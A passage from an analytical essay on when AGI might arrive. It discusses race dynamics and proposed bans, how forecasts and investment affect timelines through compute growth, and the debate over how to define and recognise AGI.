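AI differs from cloning in that companies can sell every step toward it. A slightly better model earns money this year, so a developer can approach superintelligence without deciding to build it. Grace replies that a machine likely to kill its makers has no value to them, however much it might earn beforehand. People avoid eating sand without a treaty, and good information about a deadly machine might likewise be enough to stop them from building it. Borretti similarly argues that the wealth from superintelligence would not go to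 humans, because they would lose control of it. These replies persuade only people who already accept that the danger is large, because a company that thinks it can control the machine will expect a fortune at a fairly small risk.

Some violations of an agreement would also be hard to detect. The largest AI data centers are hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city and need many specialized chips from a few manufacturers. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power. But a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, and a company can run a forbidden experiment in a data center that also serves ordinary customers. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if it limited very large training runs than if it tried to limit ideas.

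Falling costs make such an agreement weaker over time. Suppose a system costs $10 billion to build today, and better chips and algorithms cut the cost to a third each year. After five years it costs about $41 million (10 billion ÷ 3⁵), and after ten years about $170,000. A government that could enforce a ban today by watching a handful of companies would later have to watch thousands, and eventually individuals. This is the best reply to Borretti, who argues that frontier AI is easy to control because it is enormously expensive.

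The calculation assumes that costs would keep falling at the same rate under a ban. They fall partly because companies pay for research and new chips, so a ban that covered both would slow the decline. If it cut the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, reaching $41 million would take 13 to 14 years instead of five. Grace complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Keep the Future Human, an essay that proposes global limits on AI, calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and argues that limits would need less international cooperation than people suppose. That argument is more plausible for the next ten years, while the leading systems are still expensive, than for the next hundred.

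### Attempts at restraint

In an open letter in March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to The New Atlantis, the letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to.

That September, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Nobel and Turing winners signed a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as TNW reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement's organizers cited the decision to drop the commitments. In both tables, a company that keeps a unilateral promise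 to pause does badly if the other side races. One would expect a company to drop the promise if it believes a lone racer wins, but also if it thinks racing is disastrous and gives its rivals less than a one-in-four chance of holding back.

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would apply to every developer in the United States. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

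The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. A court might find that some existing models already qualify. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. President Donald Trump could veto either measure. He told the United Nations that week that he opposed a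 "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which is the situation shown in the first table.

An American ban would not bind China, and Roll Call reports that some in the technology industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI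 should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

None of these announcements limits how capable an AI system either country may build. The incident channel may still help each government learn how seriously the other takes the danger. If both already fear losing control of superintelligence, better information about each other could be enough to make restraint sensible. If either expects to win the race safely, restraint will also require inspections and penalties.

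## How beliefs move the date

The date when machines outthink humans can depend on opinion through ordinary choices about money, talent and law, as well as through treaties and bans. Investors decide how much to lend AI companies, young researchers choose what to work on, and voters decide whether a data center can go up near their homes.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the general pattern in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. People start with a false belief about their situation, act on it, and so make it true. His first example was a run on a sound bank. In another, American labor unions excluded Black workers because they expected them to break strikes. The exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, so some did take strikers' jobs, which the unions saw as proof that they had been right.

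A forecast of AGI could work the same way. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 with modest funding, but a famous forecaster says 2035. Investors believe her and pay for so many more chips and engineers that it does arrive in 2035. Her forecast is accurate only because investors believed it.

### A forecast that became a plan

The best-known forecast of this kind in computing is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components that gave a chip the lowest cost per component had been doubling about once a year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, from about 64 components to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years.

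Making a better chip requires new machines, materials and design software, which come from different companies that have to start work years in advance. A toolmaker that is ready two years too early or too late has no customers. If all the companies believe in the same date, they can plan to be ready together. According to Sarma and colleagues, the industry's American trade association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so companies and governments could plan their research around the same schedule. They quote Moore's remark that such a law becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company can see that it will fall behind if it doesn't keep to the predicted pace.

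Chips would have improved without Moore's law, because better chips make money. The forecast probably made the improvement steadier and may have made it faster, but nobody can rerun the industry's history without it to find out by how much.

### From belief to computing power

Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AGI affect the outcome in a similar way. Optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake.

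This complicates their own list of evidence about timelines. They rate capital investment as one of the more robust signals because it shows that the industry believes in near-term progress. But if forecasts attract investment, someone who cites both is partly counting the same belief twice.

Beliefs affect the date through investment. Investors who expect powerful AI soon buy shares in AI companies or lend them money. The companies buy chips and data centers, which their engineers use to train larger models and run more experiments. Some of the experiments lead to better models, which bring in revenue and persuade more people to invest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes use, takes about two years to build. A change in what investors believe may therefore take about two years to fully affect computing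 power.

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Some critics of the industry see these sums as part of a self-fulfilling prophecy. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the future comes to match the prediction "not because the prediction was accurate, but because it commanded ...", a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies where they think the future is happening, and governments put off regulation to avoid holding back their own firms. Other approaches to AI then run short of money and people.

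In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study of government AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany. All four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The study argues that such stories create a "lock-in", because investments need returns and officials have to keep their promises. The strategies show how governments talk about AI, but they are weaker evidence that this talk changed their spending.

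Other critics agree that hype brings in money but doubt that the money will bring AGI. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, writes that excitement about AGI encourages "faith-based investment strategies" in data centers, but he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He fears a financial crisis when investors lose faith. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, suggests that hype can even delay a technology. A longtime supporter of fusion energy, he complains that easy promises take money and expertise away from the hardest engineering problems. If language models cannot lead to AGI and some neglected method can, enthusiasm for language models may be delaying AGI.

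These critics therefore disagree about the direction of the effect, which depends on whether present methods work. The 2026 results make Donovan's worry less convincing for mathematics and programming than for robotics.

### What a loss of funding would do

Effective compute gives a rough idea of how much money matters. It grows for three reasons: chips deliver more computing per dollar, companies spend more dollars, and better algorithms get more out of each unit of computing. If each of these multiplies effective compute by a steady factor every year, the time needed to multiply it by K is

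years = ln K / ln(hardware × spending × algorithms),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the three factors multiply to 10, for example, a 10,000-fold gain takes four years, because 10⁴ = 10,000.

Epoch AI currently estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and the cost of training leading models by a factor of 3.5. The product of these is about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute.

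The rate of progress in algorithms is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of almost 3 a year. In 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The newer estimate covers all of training and includes gains from better training data.

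The table gives the number of years needed for a 10,000-fold gain, which is somewhat less than the estimated gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

| Yearly factor from algorithms | Spending grows 3.5 times a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 6.2 years |
| 10 | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 50 | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

Investors who stopped increasing their spending would delay the gain by about four and a half years if algorithms improve twofold a year, but by only about six months if algorithms improve fiftyfold a year. Investors' effect on the date is therefore nearly as uncertain as the rate of algorithmic progress.

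The table probably understates the delay, because it assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if companies stopped buying more computing power. Some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI's essay describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older kind of neural network called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power for the same performance in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. A company that could not afford the larger run would have got only the smaller benefit from the transformer.

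*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which reports those experiments, attributes close to 90% of the efficiency gains it accounts for up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that depend on scale in this way. Epoch AI's essay cautions that the experiments were small and that the study extrapolated their results to models about 100,000 times as large. The essay adds that AI improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

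Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, went further and modeled what happens if algorithmic progress depends entirely on computing power. They measured progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length means how long a skilled human would take. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Time horizon depends on effective compute.
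2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so the pace of improvement depends on how much computing power they have for experiments. New ideas may also get harder to find as algorithms improve.
3. From 2019 to 2025, both computing power and time horizon grew at steady exponential rates.
4. It follows that the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If one halves, so does the other.

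Over that period, time horizon doubled about every seven months. If the growth rate of computing power halved, each doubling would take 14 months, and six doublings would take seven years instead of three and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. This slowdown would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because AI would reach that level later and more of the remaining progress would fall in the slow period.

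To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family used the same algorithms throughout, so the versions differed mainly in computing power. Time horizon rose with computing power at a similar, fairly steady rate in both families, as the model predicts, but it showed signs of leveling off among the largest versions. They do not consider this evidence decisive.

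Under their assumption, flat spending slows progress much more than the table shows. If spending stops growing, computing power grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, from better chips alone, instead of 5.2. Computing power and algorithms then both improve at ln 1.49 / ln 5.2 ≈ 0.24 of their former rate, so any given gain takes about four times as long. If algorithms had been improving threefold a year, the 10,000-fold gain takes about 14 years, compared with 3.3 if spending keeps growing and 6.2 if spending stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

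The true figure is probably between 6 and 14 years in that case. Researchers can have good ideas without more chips, but they need computing power to find out which ideas work. Whitfill and colleagues also rule out the possibility that AI researchers improve AI so quickly that extra computing power hardly matters. If companies reached that stage before the money ran out, investors losing confidence later might make little difference.

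### Money that depends on expectations in 2026

AI companies have large sales, but their spending plans are much larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. If annual revenue doubled from that rate in each of the next three years, it would total about $950 billion (136 + 272 + 544), though the company would also have other expenses. Such growth is conceivable, since third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, but people will finance the plan only if they first believe in it.

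The large technology companies that own most data centers used to pay for them out of profits. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports European Central Bank findings that most of the big American ones spent more cash than they brought in this year and borrowed much of the difference. The bank cites forecasts that the biggest American technology firms could make about $5.5 trillion in capital investments by 2030. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank also counts more than $4 trillion in AI commitments that do not appear on the companies' balance sheets.

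The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that the share prices of AI companies depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", and that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to judge. In circular financing, a supplier gives its customers money to buy its products. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a cloud company that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, though no one outside the two companies has paid for computing. Croucher notes that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centers.

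The expectations weakened in November, partly because voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers. AI shares fell after the vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*), and on November 5 an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2% (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). Investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow construction and that smaller companies would struggle to borrow at higher interest rates. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-center capacity that companies expect to add in the United States in 2028.

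Losing 30% of one year's new data-center capacity might not set builders back for long, because growth is so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If new data-center capacity grew at that rate, the loss would delay builders by about five months (ln(1/0.7) / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.39 years). That would matter much less than years of flat spending.

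Two weeks later the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 10% in its worst week since 2020, although Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled. Croucher points to several other causes, including high interest rates and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, whom the board has since reinstated. Investors can also expect AI to succeed and still think AI shares cost too much. One fund manager told Reuters that AI would transform the world in the long run but that not every AI share was worth its price.

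Share prices affect the date only if companies build less as a result. Lower prices and costlier loans make it harder to raise money, especially for smaller companies with little cash. But in the week the Nasdaq fell 10%, Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest such offering ever. The market has shown how much the industry's plans depend on confidence, but not yet that a loss of confidence has slowed AI.

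### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Merton also named the opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy," which changes people's behavior in a way that keeps it from coming true. In the 1990s, for example, programmers warned that many computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. People still argue about how much would have gone wrong without them.

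People's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often allow for the reaction and still be right.

Suppose that a forecaster publishes the statement "AGI will arrive in F years", and that the true wait then becomes 2 + 0.5F years, because shorter forecasts attract more investment. If she publishes 10, AGI arrives in 7 years. If she publishes 2, it arrives in 3. Her forecast is accurate only if

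F = 2 + 0.5F,

which gives F = 4. Every other forecast pulls the date toward itself without being right. She could also find the answer by trial and error, by working out the true wait for one forecast and using it as the next. Starting from 10, she would get 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, and so on toward 4.

Now suppose that any forecast under 5 years frightens governments into a pause that makes the wait 10 years. If a forecaster publishes 4 years, the wait is 10, but if she publishes 5, there is no pause and the wait is 4.5. Every forecast below 5 is too short and every forecast of 5 or more is too long, so no public forecast is accurate. She can still privately know the true wait, because if she publishes 6 years, she knows that AGI will arrive in 5.

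The sudden jump at 5 years causes the trouble. Grunberg and Modigliani's result requires the outcome to change smoothly with the forecast and stay within fixed limits. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the true wait up the side, accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. An unbroken curve from one side of the square to the other must meet the diagonal somewhere, but a curve with a gap can jump over it.

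Real governments are less predictable than this. Suppose a forecast of 6 years or more never causes a pause, a forecast of 4 or less always does, and the chance rises evenly in between as the forecast shortens, so that a forecast of 5 has a 50% chance of causing one. The average wait then changes smoothly with the forecast, and the two match at about 5.7 years. At that forecast, there is a 16% chance of a pause, which makes the wait 10 years, and an 84% chance of no pause and a wait of about 4.8 years. The forecaster would do better to publish both possibilities with their probabilities, since the wait will not be 5.7 years in either case.

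Nobody knows enough about how people would react to a forecast to do this calculation for AGI, and most individual forecasts have little influence. But a widely shared forecast could make the date much earlier or much later. If most experts said that superintelligence was three years away, some investors would put in more money and some voters would demand a ban. The dispute about racing and restraint is partly about which reaction would be stronger.

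Self-defeating forecasts also make it harder to judge forecasters. Someone who publishes an early date to persuade governments to act may be pleased if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Her mistake would then be a sign that people listened to her, and it might be poor evidence of how well she understood the technology.

### What belief cannot do

Belief can be enough to ruin a bank, but belief in AGI only pays for the attempt. The machines still have to work.

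Physical limits can stop a trend even when a company believes in it and has the means to pursue it. When Intel introduced the Pentium 4 in 2000, it expected the design eventually to run at 10 gigahertz, or ten billion ticks a second. The company had money, talented engineers and a strong reason to succeed, but faster chips produced too much heat, and in 2004 it canceled a planned 4-gigahertz version. It turned instead to putting several slower processors on one chip. The number of components on a chip did keep growing for years afterward, as chipmakers had expected.

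The history of AI also counts against the strongest version of the claim. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI in a couple of decades since at least the middle of the twentieth century. He offers this as a reason to distrust the forecasts, but it also shows that such forecasts have often not been self-fulfilling. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but belief in his prediction did not make it come true by 1985.

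When results disappointed funders, they cut spending on AI, and people in the field call the periods that followed *AI winters*. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government largely stopped funding research on it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for a British research council, and Britain cut its support. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in programs that imitated experts by following written rules, and in special computers to run them. The programs proved expensive to maintain, ordinary computers caught up with the special ones, and the market for the special computers collapsed in 1987.

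The AI winters limit how far hype can get ahead of results, but they also show that disbelief can slow a technology that works. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks could not learn certain basic patterns. Networks with more layers can learn those patterns, but many researchers took the proof as a reason to give up on neural networks in general, and funding was scarce for more than a decade. Disbelief may have delayed the field by some years, but probably not by many decades, because the computers of the 1970s were far too slow to train anything like a modern language model.

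Investors in 2026 have more evidence than Simon's audience did. They can see customers paying Anthropic $17 billion in a quarter and AI solving famous mathematical problems. Confidence based on such results is harder to destroy than confidence based on promises, though it can also be too high. A company with a working product can still go bankrupt because it borrowed too much to build it.

Croucher compares the situation to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Companies laid far more cable than anyone needed and many went bankrupt, but the networks remained, and demand eventually caught up. Data centers could likewise outlast the companies that built them, and someone could buy the chips cheaply and go on training models. But chips lose value faster than cables. If performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, a new chip in five years will offer about seven times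 as much computing for the money. An AI crash would therefore probably leave less useful equipment behind than the telecommunications crash did, but researchers would keep the algorithms they had discovered.

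## Who decides that it has arrived

People can also move the date without affecting any machine, by changing what they call thinking. In 1950 Turing predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Because this forecast was about people, it could have come true with mediocre machines if everyone had begun to use the word loosely, and could have failed even if the machines were brilliant.

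Turing made a separate forecast about performance. He thought that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and its ignorance. The organizers announced that it had passed the Turing test, but few researchers took this seriously. The University of California San Diego produced a much stronger result in March 2025. According to Johnson, who writes for the university, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the real people to be. Turing's forecast about performance therefore came true 14 or 25 years late, depending on whether Goostman's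 result counts.

His forecast about words has only half come true. People say that a chatbot is "thinking" when it takes a while to answer, and few object. But when four professors argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence, the journal published replies that contradicted them.

### Once a machine can do it

The computer scientist Larry Tesler described how people treat intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Researchers call this habit the *AI effect*, and it makes such contradiction likely. Anyone who follows it strictly will never conclude that machine intelligence has arrived, because each task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it.

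Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. People then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, and they were right to, because they had learned that chess did not require it.

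The habit becomes unfair when a critic cannot name a task that would show what the machine still lacks, because then no result could change her mind. Deep Blue's critics could have asked it to play checkers. ARC Prize did set such a task with its unfamiliar games, which models mastered the same year.

### Drawing the line in advance

One remedy is to write the standard down before any machine meets it. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about when someone will announce a single AI system that can do four things:

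- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against interrogators who are trying to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, using a robot
- answer at least 75% of exam questions correctly in each of dozens of subjects, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

Outsiders can check most of Metaculus's criteria, and the criteria don't change when people's expectations rise. But a fixed standard can become too easy. The exam questions come from a 2020 test called MMLU. Sarma and colleagues note that GPT-3 scored about 43% on it, that GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later, and that the test now barely separates the leading models. They also think Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. A forecasting site needs a narrow target so that it can settle the question, and machines will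 usually reach a narrow target sooner than a broad one.

Under contract terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would then lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and some of its rights to OpenAI's research. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to let outsiders judge.

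The panel would still have had to interpret the definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. If machines could do the jobs that account for 40% of working hours but 55% of wages, they could do most of the work as measured by wages but not by hours. The Information reported in 2024 that an earlier agreement between the companies had used a different threshold, $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check whether a company had reached that threshold, but the profits might come from a popular product that no one would call generally intelligent.

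Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. He has suggested checking for it in two stages. The agent first attempts a large set of tasks that ordinary people can do. A team then spends months looking for an ordinary task that it fails, and if they find none, it qualifies. The search guards against a system that has merely practiced for the test. Somebody still has to decide which tasks are ordinary and whether one odd failure disqualifies a system.

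Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, which The Free Press Journal described in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Engineers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. They could check much of the result against astronomical observations. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight by a little under 0.9 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). His finished theory gives about 1.75, which matches observations. A system that reached the larger figure through a sound theory would have repeated his achievement.

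Engineers would have to keep every later text out of the training data, since even one textbook would give away the answer. That would leave much less text to train on, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little data. A pass would be extraordinary, since almost every human being would fail this test. For the same reason, a failure would be weak evidence about whether AI can match ordinary people.

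### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) agree that it exists. The panelists are to judge by the 90th-percentile professional in each occupation, but a footnote in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the standard as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard is higher, since in a profession of 1,000 people the 90th percentile is roughly the hundredth best. Two panelists who agree about everything a system can do could still vote differently because they had different standards in mind.

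Anyone who answers this question is forecasting an opinion. Suppose a forecaster is 87.5% sure that AI will meet the standard before 2100, and thinks that the panel has a 10% chance of getting it wrong either way. The chance that the panel will say AGI exists is then

0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80.

She should answer 80%, the median expert's answer. If she thinks the panel is equally likely to err in either direction, her answer will always be closer to 50% than her own probability of AGI.

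The institute itself overlooked this distinction in an earlier LEAP report, which said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The survey had asked what percentage of the panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. A blogger known as titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and credited another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, with catching it.

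The two can be far apart. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90 of 100 panelists to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20 of them to. Her average expectation is

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 panelists.

So she should answer 36%, although she gives rapid progress only a 23% chance. The institute penalizes the square of each error, which makes the probability-weighted average of her two outcomes the best answer. If it penalized the size of the error instead, she should answer 20%, the more likely outcome.

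Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks many others probably did too. The 23% may therefore be an average of answers to different questions. The institute corrected the report, which now describes the figure as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid".

The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who works there, added that asking about the panel makes even a stubborn respondent report what his peers will say. titotal replied that experts with different views could give the same number. One expert may answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, and another because he thinks the panel will vote at random. The best solution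 is titotal's proposal to ask people both what they expect to happen and what they expect the panel to say. LEAP's newer question about AGI at least asks for a probability, so respondents are less likely to confuse it with a share of votes.

### Abilities that do not rise together

All these methods assume that AGI arrives at a definite point. Some researchers object that there is no such point, because AI improves unevenly across fields. Suppose that machines reach expert level at programming in 2025, mathematics in 2026, law in 2029, teaching in 2034 and nursing in 2048. Someone who defines AGI as expert ability in most of these fields will date it to 2029. Someone who requires four of the five will say 2034, and someone who requires all five will say 2048, 19 years after the first date.

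*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* article, makes a similar point about people. It calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have reached it in one sense and not in another. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls AI systems "savants" if they are superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains that she uses this idea to criticize the assumption that AI moves in a straight line from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence.

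The best recent evidence of unevenness is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. To measure consistency, the researchers counted a group as solved only if a model got all four variants right on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. By this standard, the five models averaged 86%.

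Some drop is inevitable when one mistake makes a whole set of 16 answers count as wrong. If a model is right 97.8% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). GPT-6.2 Astra had that accuracy but got 16 in a row right 92.4% of the time. Its errors must therefore cluster on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. These errors are mostly in visual perception, which caused 73% of the wrong answers across all the models.

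Humans do less well in the comparison than the title suggests. Individual raters, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models got on a single try. If a rater's mistakes were independent, she would get four such questions in a row right only 68% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because Kelly and colleagues did not test how consistent people are. They also kept only questions that at least three of four raters had solved and at least one earlier model had failed, which favors the human raters.

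People and models found different types of question hard. Raters did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which raters found easy. Across 19 types of question, those harder for people tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). If intelligence were a single quantity and the questions measured it, the two orders of difficulty should have been similar.

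Sarma and colleagues accept much of this objection but deny that it makes AGI meaningless. If AGI means doing *every* task at the level of a human expert, the definition is still coherent, and machines with uneven abilities don't yet reach that level in every field. It does become hard to judge how close they are. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be a year or decades away from AGI, depending on which fields are left.

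Their reply works, but it makes the date depend on the machine's weakest ability. It also sets a standard that no person meets, since the best surgeon alive may be a poor translator. A machine may be more capable overall than any individual human for years before it qualifies.

### The claim that it is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use the individual human as their standard and argue that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. Johnson describes their three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, as in Turing's game; expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think that models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third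 because few people reach it.

They answer the usual objections in the same way. Models make things up, but people also have false memories. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published in *Nature* and in a longer version online, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this redefines the term. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests are poor evidence of that. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could also do this with new photographs, but no one concluded that they could reason. The reply also cites an experiment in which people and language models rated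 the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models stayed confident.

Part of this dispute is factual, and the facts have changed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems, since those problems may have stayed open because they were obscure. But the unit distance problem was not obscure, and models have learned unfamiliar games. The complaint about reliability has held up better, given the blind spots Kelly and colleagues found.

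Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*. Engineers built language models to predict text, and Vannacci argues that this known mechanism is enough to explain their behavior without appealing to intelligence. Human minds have no such known explanation. On this view, establishing AGI would require behavior that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

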